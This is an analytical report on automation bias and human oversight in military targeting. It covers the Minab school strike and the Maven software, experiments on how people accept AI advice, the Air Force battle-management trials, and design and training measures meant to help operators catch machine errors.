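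The UN mission concluded that the United States had intentionally targeted the building, and rejected the idea that a missile meant for the base had gone astray, according to Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*. This does not establish that anyone knew it was a school, because a planner who mistook the building for a naval facility and ordered a missile strike on it would also have targeted it intentionally. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, but news reports differ on the offence. EconoTimes gives "making a civilian object the object of an attack", while Anzalone quotes a passage about an indiscriminate attack. The mission also examined a strike on a sports centre in Lamerd, which may explain the difference.

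A Just Security article published before CNN's report on the warnings argued that prosecutors would probably struggle to prove a war crime if nobody in the targeting chain knew about the school. It described dereliction of duty, an offence under US military law, as a more realistic charge because it can rest on negligence. The bypassed warnings strengthen the case against commanders, but a warning about an old record is less specific than one about children in the building.

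### Human error or AI?

In March, officials briefed on the military's preliminary inquiry told The New York Times that Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated DIA data. Investigators had examined whether AI models or other data programs were to blame, but the officials thought new technology was unlikely to be the cause. They called the strike a human error of a kind that is common in wartime and sometimes devastating.

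Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed the mistake on the people who gather intelligence and analyse satellite photographs for target lists. Albergotti argues that AI probably would not have made it, since a closer analysis of the images, or simply an internet search, could have revealed the school.

In September, Bloomberg gave a different account, citing people involved in the internal review. According to EconoTimes's summary, the records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven included it among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. Some Central Command personnel trusted the software's recommendations too much. Maven had also cut the time spent on proposed target lists from hours to minutes. Specialists in civilian harm had not assessed the site, partly because of staff cuts. Bloomberg did not report that the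 software ordered or carried out the strike. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision.

The two accounts can be reconciled because they describe different stages of the error. The March officials were explaining where the wrong label came from. There is good evidence that people created it and failed to correct it, so a language model need not have invented anything. Bloomberg's sources were describing what happened later, when software put the site on a list and officers had to decide whether to trust the label. Just Security had already suggested that software might have "laundered" the old classification by making it seem better supported by analysis than it was.

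Neither account is conclusive. The March officials spoke within two weeks of the strike, when investigators still did not understand why nobody had verified the data. Bloomberg's sources had more time, but they were anonymous, and outsiders cannot see how they concluded that officers trusted Maven too much. The Los Angeles Times article may not independently confirm Bloomberg's reporting, since The Decoder says DIA gave its reply to Bloomberg. Albergotti's argument about what AI would have noticed is plausible, but it concerns a check that reviewers could have requested and may never have used.

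CNN's report also complicates the charge of over-trust. If officers accepted a recommended target but dismissed alerts about its age, they relied too much on the software's recommendation and too little on its alerts.

The Pentagon's review could clear up much of this. Associated Press (2026) reported in July that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck, yet had released no findings after more than 120 days. Members of Congress demanded the findings that month (Stewart and Ali, 2026). In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to delay publication until after the November midterm elections. As of 23 October, the Pentagon had announced no release date. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, had testified only that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

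### When software sets the pace

Software can affect how carefully people work without giving them any wrong information, so "human or AI" may be a false choice. Suppose a headquarters has 20 people who each review targets for 12 hours a day, or 240 hours in total, and a proper check, with recent imagery and a search of public sources, takes two hours.

- With 60 targets a day, they have 240 ÷ 60 = 4 hours for each.
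- With 1,000 targets a day, they have 240 ÷ 1,000 = 0.24 hours, or about 14 minutes.

These reviewers could properly check 120 targets a day. Compiling a target list used to take hours of staff work, which limited how many targets reached them. Software removes that limit but doesn't make it quicker to find out what a building is used for. An investigator who asks who approved the school will find a reviewer who had 14 minutes to check the target and whose record called it a "naval facility". Blaming only that reviewer would make them a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little control over.

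Maven made it practical to attack about 1,000 targets in a day, but commanders chose that pace. Their choice fits the law of stretched systems. Speed also has military value, since a slower campaign would have given Iran more time to move its missiles or repair its defences.

A larger campaign can also produce more errors even if each check is as careful as before. The White House said that US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or over 340 a day. If one target in 1,000 were wrong (again an invented rate), about 13 strikes would have hit the wrong place.

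Time pressure seems to explain why commanders bypassed the warnings in 2026, but not why the site's incorrect label had survived until then. The military had known about the site for years and could have checked it long before the war. Reviewers looked at the building several times, presumably under much less pressure, without correcting the record. The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade is another reason to doubt that the pace was to blame for the Minab strike.

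Records from Central Command could show how much difference the software made. These would be especially useful:

1. How the school got onto the first day's list. If planners had selected it before Maven recommended it, the recommendation probably mattered little.
2. How long reviewers spent on the site, and whether they opened any recent images.
3. Whether the time spent on each target, and the share of targets that reviewers rejected, fell as the list grew.
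4. Whether officers checked Maven's recommendations less thoroughly than targets proposed by colleagues, when the intelligence was equally old.

The case against the software would be much weaker if the logs recorded that a reviewer had an hour and a current image and still approved the school as a target. Controlled experiments have measured how AI advice changes reviewers' decisions, but they cannot establish what happened in this headquarters.

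Published claims about an Israeli system include the kind of figures missing for Minab. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the Israeli military had used a program called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. His sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, said reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly checking that the person was male. They said the military knew from a sample that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

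At 20 seconds each, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. With a 10% error rate, about 3,700 people would be wrongly marked, though not everyone on the list was attacked.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. This requirement does not show how long analysts spent on each target, so the most important claim remains unresolved. If Abraham's sources are right, Lavender is a clearer case than Minab of people accepting a known error rate and then checking too quickly to reduce it.

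### The people who were not there

The Pentagon had recently reduced the staff who looked for civilians near targets. Its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence had been part of a programme to reduce civilian harm, and ProPublica reports that this mission was dissolved after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made "lethality" a top priority. *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reports that top commanders had all told Hegseth in 2025 to keep the programme intact.

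It is hard to know whether these specialists would have saved the school. They could have found its website in minutes, but only if someone had asked them to assess what looked like a naval building. With about 1,000 targets on the first day, a small team would have had to choose which to assess, and might have started with sites already known to be near homes and hospitals.

The cuts only partly fit the argument of Hoffman, Cullen and Hawley, who warned that armed forces would spend less on people because they expected machines to do the work. Hegseth's stated reason was a different view of what the military is for. But the Pentagon has since moved closer to the pattern they described. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reports that it cut key civilian-protection staff, scrapped a records database and developed an AI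 assistant to speed up the work.

### Central Command's changes

Central Command responded with stricter procedures and more AI. It worked with Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office to make dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Analysts also get more information from public sources and have stricter rules for reviewing and updating planned targets before a strike.

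| What went wrong | Stricter review | More AI checking |
|---|---|---|
| The database had an outdated label. | Could catch it if reviewers look at recent images. | Could probably catch a school with a website and a visible playground. |
| The analyst's note was in an unconnected tool. | Helps only if reviewers search that tool. | Helps only if engineers connect the tool. |
| Commanders bypassed warnings. | Helps if they cannot skip the refresh without giving a reason. | Adds warnings that they can also bypass. |
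| Officers trusted Maven's recommendations too much. | Helps if reviewers have enough time. | Could make this worse if officers treat an unflagged target as safe. |
| Civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site. | Does not replace their expertise. | Can do some of their searching. |

The AI checks are probably the best remedy for the outdated label. Software can compare thousands of old records with maps and recent images without getting tired, and Minab would have been an easy case. A clinic with no website behind a plain wall would be harder. Whether the checks reduce errors overall also depends on what people stop doing once they have them. Suppose that five of 1,000 targets are really civilian, and that people recognise every mistake the software flags:

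- If people check every target without help and catch half the mistakes, 2.5 remain on average.
- If the software flags 80% and people check only the flagged targets, one remains.
- If the software flags 40% and people check only the flagged targets, three remain.

Relying on the software alone is an improvement in the second case but makes things worse in the third. If people kept checking every target as carefully as before, even the weaker software would help, leaving 1.5 mistakes. Central Command would need to test the system on sites whose use has changed, including obscure ones, to know which case applies.

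The bypassed warnings need a different remedy, since another alert will achieve little if a commander in a hurry can dismiss it the same way. A stronger rule would automatically remove a fixed target from the list when the intelligence on it is too old, and let a commander restore it only by giving a reason and a name. Urgent strikes could still go ahead, but ignoring the warning would take more effort than heeding it.

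Some of the lost staff may also return, since Rose and Allam report that the Pentagon is considering partly restoring the civilian-protection programme. Maven still cannot correct the military's authoritative databases by itself. If the software flags a school and an officer removes it from that night's target list, the old label stays in the database until someone changes it, and another planner could retrieve it a month later.

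## Experiments on people supervising and checking military AI

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether officers trusted Maven too much before the Minab strike, because nobody has published how often they rejected its other recommendations. Accident investigations usually lack this information because they start from a case that went wrong. In an experiment, researchers can give people right and wrong advice at random, tell some that it came from a machine and others that it came from a colleague, and count how often each group accepts it.

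### People who know a little about AI

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's from features such as wing and tail shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and 10 or 7 seconds to answer. In most rounds a supposed teammate then recommended an answer, and participants could switch to it or keep their own.

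The teammate was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and either had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still going through it. The researchers also randomised whether the recommendation was right.

Participants switched their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. Horowitz and Kahn scored participants on a single index of how much they knew about AI, how familiar they were with it and how much experience they had with it. When the advice came from an AI, people at the bottom of the index had a 20% chance of switching. The chance rose to 25% for people further up and fell to 16% for those at the top. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who have learned a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

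In the raw data, switching peaked near the average score, so the people who "know a little" are ordinary members of the public. The estimate for the top of the index is less reliable because three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 25 of about 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

Switching to the AI's answer is also not always a sign of automation bias. Horowitz and Kahn's main measure includes switches by participants who used the AI well, dropping a wrong answer because the AI was right. Participants averaged 2.65 right answers out of five in practice, or 53%, compared with 50% expected from guessing, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice. Those who got every practice round right switched to the AI's answer 18% of the time, against more than 25% for those who got none right, so people did rely less on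 the AI when they had reason to trust themselves.

### West Point cadets

Most of the 9,000 people in the earlier survey will never have to identify an aircraft. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 survey respondents who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

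The best comparison uses the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3% of the time (uncertainty range 4.4% to 12.1%) and the civilians 18.2% (15.0% to 21.3%). The ranges do not overlap. These rates are adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, and background and trust in AI. The paper also gives unadjusted rates of 3.9% and 9.0%, but these appear to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right.

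Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time, which would mean that cadets were better than civilians at resisting bad advice but rejected good advice just as often. This figure is doubtful. The paper describes an analysis of rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the analysis includes too many rounds for that. The civilians played 7,020 rounds. Half were easier ones, and about 45% of those had AI advice. That makes roughly 1,580 rounds, almost the same as the 1,592 in the analysis. The analysis therefore seems to include people who answered correctly and kept their answer after the AI agreed, even though they had not rejected any advice.

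Kahn and colleagues think the cadets may have done better because they learn about military technology and AI at West Point, but don't claim to have proved it. The civilians came from nine countries and took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets. The cadets were also much better at the task to begin with, getting 77% right in practice against the civilians' 52%. Statistical adjustment can account for some of these differences, but not all of them.

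The cadets' situation also differed greatly from a Patriot crew's. They took a 12-minute survey for a tiny amount of course credit, and half of the advice they received was wrong. An operator on a night shift who has seen the same system get everything right for months has much less reason to expect a mistake. The AI in the experiment gave only an answer, so the results may not apply to a language model that also produces a fluent justification for its recommendation.

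### When a reviewer makes things worse

A reviewer can accept a wrong answer or override a right one, and both count towards the error rate of the person and machine together:

team error = (AI wrong × reviewer accepts) + (AI right × reviewer wrongly overrides)

Suppose the AI is wrong 5% of the time and the reviewer overrides 2% of its right answers.

- If the reviewer catches half of the AI's errors, team error is (0.05 × 0.5) + (0.95 × 0.02) = 0.025 + 0.019 = 4.4%.
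- If the reviewer catches a tenth, it is (0.05 × 0.9) + (0.95 × 0.02) = 0.045 + 0.019 = 6.4%.

The first reviewer lowers the AI's 5% error rate, but the second raises it. To break even, a reviewer has to catch 38% of the AI's errors (1.9 ÷ 5 = 0.38).

The better the AI, the harder it is for a reviewer to help. If the reviewer still overrides 2% of right answers:

| AI error rate | Errors the reviewer adds | Share of AI errors the reviewer must catch to break even |
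|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6% | 8% |
| 5% | 1.9% | 38% |
| 3% | 1.94% | 65% |
| 1% | 1.98% | Impossible |

In the last row, even a reviewer who caught every AI error would leave the team with an error rate of 1.98%, about twice the AI's own. If a force upgrades its software but keeps the same reviewers, their checks could therefore go from useful to harmful even if they work just as carefully as before. The remedy would be for reviewers to override the AI only on strong grounds, such as a recent photograph that contradicts the record.

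The calculation assumes that every case has one right answer, that a reviewer who catches an error replaces it with that answer, and that the reviewer is equally reliable all day. Its least realistic assumption is that accepting a wrong answer is as bad as overriding a right one. When officers review targets, the first mistake can mean bombing a school, while the second usually means leaving a military target for another day. Per 100 decisions, the reviewer who catches a tenth of the errors prevents 0.5 wrong strikes and causes 1.9 missed targets. The review is still worthwhile if a wrong strike is more than 3.8 times as bad as a missed target, and few people would doubt that it is. In missile defence, though, wrongly overriding the machine can let a missile through, so the same reviewer could lead to deaths.

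People who review a program's advice can do worse than if they had always followed it. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which students steered a simulated ship away from collisions with advice from a program that was right 87% of the time. They followed the advice 71% of the time and rejected it the other 29%. Even if they caught every error, they must have rejected correct advice in at least 16% of cases, whereas always following the program would have been wrong in only 13%. They were especially reluctant to follow advice to turn left, because it broke a navigation rule they had learned.

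In tests of AI assistants in fighter cockpits some years ago, at least one pilot switched the assistant off before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*.

### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The strongest evidence that AI can reduce errors in military planning comes from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In these experiments, software teams build tools for part of the work of battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. The Air Force then compares the results with those of serving personnel working unaided. After the first experiment, in 2025, the Air Force said that AI had made planning seven times faster with no more mistakes than people made.

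The second, in July 2025, was about choosing the best available weapon for a target. Six companies and one military team had two weeks to write their software. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software was about as accurate as people, and that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour.

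Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the project, was more guarded in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while people produced three in about 16 minutes, but some of the software's plans would not have worked. The errors were subtle. Claude gave The War Zone the example of a plan that used an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather.

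The software produced each plan 400 times faster than people did by hand, but someone still has to find the bad plans. If an officer takes a minute to check each of the software's ten plans, the whole job takes just over ten minutes, compared with 16 minutes to make three plans by hand. That is a useful gain, but far less than 400-fold. At the same rate, checking 300 solutions per problem (6,000 solutions to 20 problems) would take five hours for each problem.

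Some of the errors would be easier to handle than the formula for team error suggests. One tool's recommendations were valid 70% of the time, and a single adjustment would have raised that to more than 90%. More than two-thirds of its errors therefore had a common cause. A reviewer could have caught these errors together by recognising the pattern, but might otherwise have missed them all.

In the third experiment, in September 2025, personnel from the United States, Canada and Britain planned responses to problems such as an air base under attack or a drifting Navy vessel. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an Air Force article by Henley, reports that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the plans people made. The software took less than a minute, while people typically took about 19 minutes.

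Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team that led the experiment, listed caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately put people under stress and given them problems outside their normal training. One participant was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone had to absorb about 20 pages of unfamiliar documents, and people forgot or misremembered parts. The company behind the winning tool had reworked the same material beforehand so its software could process it.

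These conditions were partly fair, since tired people in wars also face problems they have not trained for, and the software had not seen the data before either. But 48% is a poor estimate of how well planners do their usual work, and 97% is the best tool's score, not a typical one. It would have been fairer to compare the best crew with the best tool, or the average crew with the average tool.

Henley does not say how many people took part, how many plans were made, who judged whether a plan was viable, or whether the judges knew which plans came from software. A small sample alone would not explain the result. Even if people had made only 25 plans, 12 of them viable, their true rate could plausibly be from 30% to 67%, far below 97%. Biased scoring is harder to rule out. The team that ran the experiment is also responsible for developing this kind of technology, although specialists from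 the Air Force Research Laboratory's human performance wing took part.

The third experiment also left out much of the weather. Organisers announced it by hand instead, for example by declaring an airfield closed. The results are therefore little evidence of whether the tools had stopped making mistakes like the one with the infrared weapon in the clouds.

Even if both percentages are right, they describe people and software working separately. For a tool with a 3% error rate, a reviewer who overrides 2% of valid plans has to catch 65% of the bad ones to avoid increasing the error rate. Operators who produced a viable plan only half the time might struggle with that, though it's often easier to recognise a bad plan than to devise a good one. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the software's output "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. That suggests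 people could improve the software's plans instead of accepting or rejecting them.

In May 2026 the Air Force linked three kinds of tool, one to identify what was happening, one to match it with available weapons and other capabilities, and one to write the plans. Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) that his team could do five or six taskings in the time it used to need for one. Ohlund said that analysis of the data was still under way.

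Errors can add up when tools are linked. If each of the three tools were right 97% of the time, and any mistake spoiled the plan, only about 91% of plans (0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97) would be sound. A person who checked only the final plan might not see that the first tool had misidentified the target. Another DASH followed in July 2026. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes faster work and real-time measurement of each trial, but gives no error rates.

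The DASH results count against a simple version of the 2016 argument by Hoffman and colleagues, because software that produces twice as many viable plans would remove many errors that people now make. The results do not yet show how many errors would remain if officers used the software every day. Ohlund said that none of the tools in the third experiment was ready for operational use, and that writing plans was only one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force could carry out.

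### Explanations and confidence displays

Reviewers who accept too much wrong advice might accept less of it if the software showed its reasoning. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) tested this with 131 undergraduates. In each of 200 simulated missions, they chose between two uncrewed vehicles by weighing travel time, fuel and the risk of discovery. A program recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. For half the missions, it also displayed graphs of its calculations, so a student could see, for instance, that it had ignored rain on the route.

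With the graphs, students accepted more of the right advice, decided faster and found the work easier. But they did not reject more of the wrong advice, even though the mistakes were visible on the screen. In terms of the formula, the explanations reduced wrong overrides but not accepted errors. Overall accuracy improved, but this kind of improvement would help a crew that rejects too many sound recommendations much more than a headquarters worried about approving the wrong building as a target.

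*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* also cites a 2023 experiment in which explanations did help people reject wrong advice, but only when the researchers had told them the program was relatively unreliable. People seem to study the explanations when they already have reason to doubt the program.

About half of the 131 students also saw whether the program was "highly" (90%) or "somewhat" (60%) confident. This made no overall difference to accuracy. When confidence was lower, students rejected more of the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

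A 2006 study of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft found that confidence displays reduced automation bias. Low-confidence advice in the study was right only 25% of the time, so pilots who rejected all of it did well. But advice that is right 60% of the time is worth following if the person has nothing better to go on, so a confidence display probably helps most when low confidence means the advice is likely to be wrong.

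Pharmer and colleagues also found no benefit from confidence ratings in their ship simulation. They had more success when they explained beforehand what the program took into account. The 72 students in their first experiment followed the program's advice more often, and steered more safely, than those in the earlier study. However, the researchers had also changed the program to give weight to the rules of navigation, which may have made its advice easier to accept even without the explanation.

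They also found that students' stated trust in the program was only weakly related to how often they followed it. This is a reason to be cautious about reports from DASH that operators' trust in the tools grew with use. An operator can say she trusts a system and still check it carefully, or distrust it and follow it because she is busy.

Another option is to show people the analysis without a recommendation, so that they reach their own conclusion. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, with 142 students doing much the same vehicle task. Without recommendations, students were better at noticing when the system's information was wrong, but they chose the best vehicle less often and took longer. That trade-off might be acceptable to officers looking for outdated records in a target database, but probably not to an air-defence crew with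 a minute to decide.

Letting people choose how much explanation they saw did not improve their accuracy either. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025), students asked for fuller explanations on 41% of missions, and more often when a mission seemed difficult. Raising the stakes of a mission did not change how often they asked, which is discouraging if operators are expected to check more carefully when a mistake would be worse. Fuller explanations did not improve accuracy in this study even when everyone had to see them, though the research group's pooled results still favour them.

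All of the vehicle experiments used students and the same simulated task. Experiments on students can show general habits of attention, but students lack the professional knowledge to notice an odd recommendation. An experienced planner might learn much more from the same graphs, or might be so used to the software that she no longer looks at them.

### Planted errors and practice with failures

Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with the software's output and verify it independently. One way is to ask people for their own answer before showing them the software's. The aircraft experiments did this in every round, which may be one reason cadets were so hard to mislead. Officers who start from a list Maven has ranked have no earlier answer of their own to compare it with.

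Supervisors can also plant errors, such as a school labelled as a barracks, to keep reviewers alert and measure how many they catch. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, also cited by Kahn and colleagues, indirectly supports this. It found that people made more automation-bias errors with a machine that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Occasional failures may therefore keep people checking. But they could also make people suspicious of good advice, so a trial would need to count wrong overrides as well as missed errors.

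Planted errors can be used to measure a team's catch rate, which the review formula depends on and most headquarters presumably don't know. A precise estimate requires many planted errors. If a team catches 20 of 40, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 65%, so the test can't show whether the team is above the 38% break-even point in the first example. If it catches 200 of 400, the range narrows to between 45% and 55%. The planted errors also have to be about as hard to spot as real ones, because easier ones would make the team look better than it is.

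It is harder to tell from these studies whether practice with failures helps. Each student in the 200-mission experiment saw about 50 wrong recommendations and learned after every mission whether the program had been right. Explanations still did not help them reject more of the wrong ones. Because every student had this practice, the experiment cannot show how they would have done without it. Hawley's trial course for Patriot crews, built around difficult cases, had positive results with soldiers, but it tested a whole teaching method rather than exposure to failures alone.

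Operators get far less practice at handling wrong advice in ordinary operations than in a laboratory. Advice was wrong in half of the rounds in the aircraft experiments, a quarter of the vehicle missions and about an eighth of the turns recommended in the ship simulation. If a fielded system errs once in 1,000 cases, an operator would have to review about 50,000 cases to see as many wrong answers as those students saw in two hours.

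## Designing systems and training operators for expected error

Operators see few of a machine's mistakes on ordinary duty, so designers have to make those mistakes easier to notice and correct, and instructors have to give operators practice at handling them. Hawley thinks military automation is on a "dangerous middle ground", where machines are not reliable enough to work alone and people are not good at stepping in. He expects this to last for the foreseeable future.

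The evidence that crews make these errors is much stronger than the evidence that any particular remedy prevents them. Accident reports suggest where a different screen or a harder training exercise might have helped, but few published studies compare operational crews with and without a remedy.

### Coactive design

In 2014 Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and other colleagues published a method called coactive design, for people and machines that depend on each other to finish a task. It has three aims:

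- Observability: people can see the machine's state and what it has detected.
- Predictability: people can anticipate what it will do well enough to plan around it.
- Directability: people can change what it does while it is working.

The method also applies these aims in the other direction, so that the machine has the information it needs about the people.

Suppose a missile battery's computer has labelled an object hostile. An observable system displays the speed, altitude and missing IFF reply that led to the label. A predictable one shows that it will launch in 25 seconds. A directable one has a button that holds fire on that object while the computer continues with the others. An operator who can see that the evidence is doubtful but does not know that a launch is imminent may spend too long checking it. If her only control turns off the whole defence, she has to either risk shooting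 down a friendly aircraft or leave the base undefended.

In this method, designers list the steps of a task and ask who can do each one, who could help, and what the helper would need. For the 2003 Tornado engagement, they could have listed battalion headquarters as able to help identify the track, and noted that this help would require a fast radio link, which the battery lacked.

A team from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition used coactive design in the DARPA Robotics Challenge, where operators used a poor communications link to guide robots through jobs such as opening doors and turning valves. The team finished second in the 2015 final. This is encouraging, but the result doesn't show how much was due to the method and how much to the team's skill. A Patriot recruit will also know far less about the system than those engineers knew about their robot.

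### Showing the mode and the failed sensor

Near Karbala, the tactical director ordered launchers to ready without knowing or remembering that the batteries were in automatic mode. A better display would put the consequence beside the control, for example "Making a launcher ready will fire at track 12". This label would be cheap to add and would supply the one fact the director was missing. A label reading only "automatic" might not have helped, because a person under pressure can read the word without thinking through what it implies.

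On USS Gettysburg, the watch did not know that its IFF was failing. A warning about a faulty sensor should appear next to the evidence the fault affects, so each unknown contact could carry the note "No IFF reply; IFF unreliable since 20:15". A sailor who came on duty at 23:00 would see the note even if nobody had mentioned the fault at the handover. A general fault light is easier to miss, especially among many others.

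Equipment often cannot detect its own failure, but a ship can test its IFF on aircraft it has already identified in another way, such as its own helicopter or jets that the carrier's controllers are guiding in. Take the invented figures from the Gettysburg example, in which a working system shows replies from 95% of friendly aircraft and a faulty one from 20%. The computer queries five known friendly aircraft and warns the crew if at least three show no reply:

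- chance of a warning when the system is faulty: about 94%
- chance of a warning when it is working: about 0.1%

A check every ten minutes would give a false warning about once in six days, which a crew could probably tolerate. This calculation assumes that replies fail independently. An intermittent fault could also begin just after a check.

A failed IFF system also meets the condition under which confidence displays seem to help most, because a crew that assumed every contact without an IFF reply was a missile would usually be wrong.

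### Settings between manual and automatic

Instead of Patriot's mostly all-or-nothing automatic mode, a battery could have separate settings for different targets, much as Aegis crews can write separate rules for different tracks. A cautious set might look like this:

| Track | Who decides | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missile, confirmed by a different kind of sensor | Computer | Fires |
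| Ballistic missile, seen only by Patriot radars | Operator, unless a commander has declared a saturation attack | Holds fire |
| Anti-radiation missile | Operator | Holds fire |
| Aircraft | Operator, with permission from headquarters | Holds fire |

These settings would probably have prevented the launch near Karbala, because another kind of sensor would have been unlikely to confirm a missile that did not exist. They would not have saved the Tornado, because the operators who shot it down approved the launch.

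The table leaves it to a commander to declare a saturation attack, rather than letting the computer switch to automatic by itself when many missiles appear at once. The day after the F/A-18 shootdown, the crew that had fired saw fifteen ballistic missiles on their screen, apparently all false. A computer set to switch after the fifth missile would have fired on them. A commander may be looking at the same false tracks, however.

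Finer settings also create more opportunities for mode errors. Four kinds of target with two settings each allow 2⁴ = 16 combinations, compared with two modes now, and few operators could remember the effects of all sixteen. Offering three or four named combinations would be safer than letting crews mix settings freely. Aegis's record in the Red Sea is the best practical support for this approach, but it is weak evidence because the two systems differ in so many other ways.

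### Places to redirect the machine

Hawley uses the term "decision leverage points" for the moments when an operator can influence an engagement that the computer is mostly running. One is the chance to abort an interceptor in flight, but it comes very late. A system might also let the operator intervene earlier by holding fire on a single track, ordering another IFF query, or telling the computer which target to engage first. The Army's Weapon Safe control is less selective because it requires consent for every engagement.

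A leverage point is a safeguard only if people can use it in time. Suppose the computer announces each launch 25 seconds ahead. An operator who has been following the track may need 12 seconds to check its speed and press "hold". One who looks up from another screen may need 35, which is too long to stop the launch. Designers should measure how long tired crews take to respond before they count the button as a safeguard.

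Nobody has published a trial of these controls on Patriot crews, so the case for them rests largely on Hawley's experience. The second F/A-18 incident also supports the case, since the officers who held fire had the time and information to use their discretion.

The machine still needs a sensible default when nobody uses a control. A default is safe only under certain conditions, so designers have to identify the faults that could remove those conditions. The Predator B that crashed at Nogales had an emergency route for a lost radio link, but the route depended on a working engine. The default is harder to choose for an attack drone with terminal guidance that loses its link to jamming. Nobody can correct a mistake if the drone continues, but a jammer can defeat every attack if the drone turns away. A commander could choose the default before launch, allowing the drone to continue over an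 open field but not over a town.

### Hawley's three requirements

Hawley thinks forces can use highly automated weapons prudently if they meet three requirements.

1. Users accept that the system is fallible. They learn from experience when they can trust it and when they should check more carefully.
2. Crews build expertise through hands-on practice with "tough cases".
3. Developers revise the system as people learn how it behaves.

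Meeting the first requirement takes more than a general warning that the computer can be wrong. A Patriot crew, for instance, needs to know that false tracks seem more likely when several batteries operate close together, and that a friendly aircraft descending towards its base can resemble an anti-radiation missile. The crew can then check a few tracks carefully instead of doubting all of them.

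Hawley explains the second requirement by comparing operators with software. Crews who learn only rote drills become brittle, like an algorithm, because they can handle only the cases the drills cover. A typical drill might teach an operator who sees a missile symbol to query the IFF and engage if there is no reply. The crew that shot down the Tornado acted promptly and followed roughly these steps.

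A harder exercise could show the same symbol and the same silence, but give the object an altitude and speed consistent with an aircraft returning to base. The instructor would then ask what else the crew could check in the remaining 40 seconds. In the next exercise, the object should look equally odd but turn out to be a missile. Without cases in which the computer is right, crews could pass the course by always assuming it is wrong.

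The third requirement conflicts with the Pentagon's usual practice, which Hawley calls an "irreversible waterfall". Officials specify the system in detail at the start, then the project goes through development, testing and deployment in that order. But users of a new automated system need time to learn what it can do, and often have to work out for themselves how to use it. A developer who watched Patriot units use launcher standby as a safety catch in 2003 could have seen that the system lacked a control before its absence contributed to a death.

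Frequent revisions to a system create their own risks, because each change can introduce a new fault or make an operator's knowledge out of date. Meeting the requirement therefore takes more testing and retraining as well as frequent updates.

### Practising for rare failures

Crews can use simulators to practise for failures they seldom meet. Hawley's most serious doubt about simulators is that it's difficult to train for extreme situations, where skilled intervention matters most. A simulator can reproduce only the failures that someone has recorded or imagined. Patriot's trainer could not generate the false tracks that crews were seeing in Kuwait, so fixing the data recorders might have improved training as much as another week of classes.

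Trainees in a simulator also know that something is about to go wrong, so an unannounced test during a normal shift would be more realistic. But planting a false target in a live missile battery's system is dangerous. Supervisors would first have to disconnect the launchers, which would leave the battery unable to defend anyone. Headquarters that review fixed targets days before a strike can plant errors much more safely.

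The time required may be smaller than it sounds. Suppose instructors identify 30 kinds of hard case, and each crew practises every kind four times a year for half an hour:

- per crew: 30 × 4 × 0.5 = 60 hours a year
- for a battalion with 15 crews: 60 × 15 = 900 instructor hours

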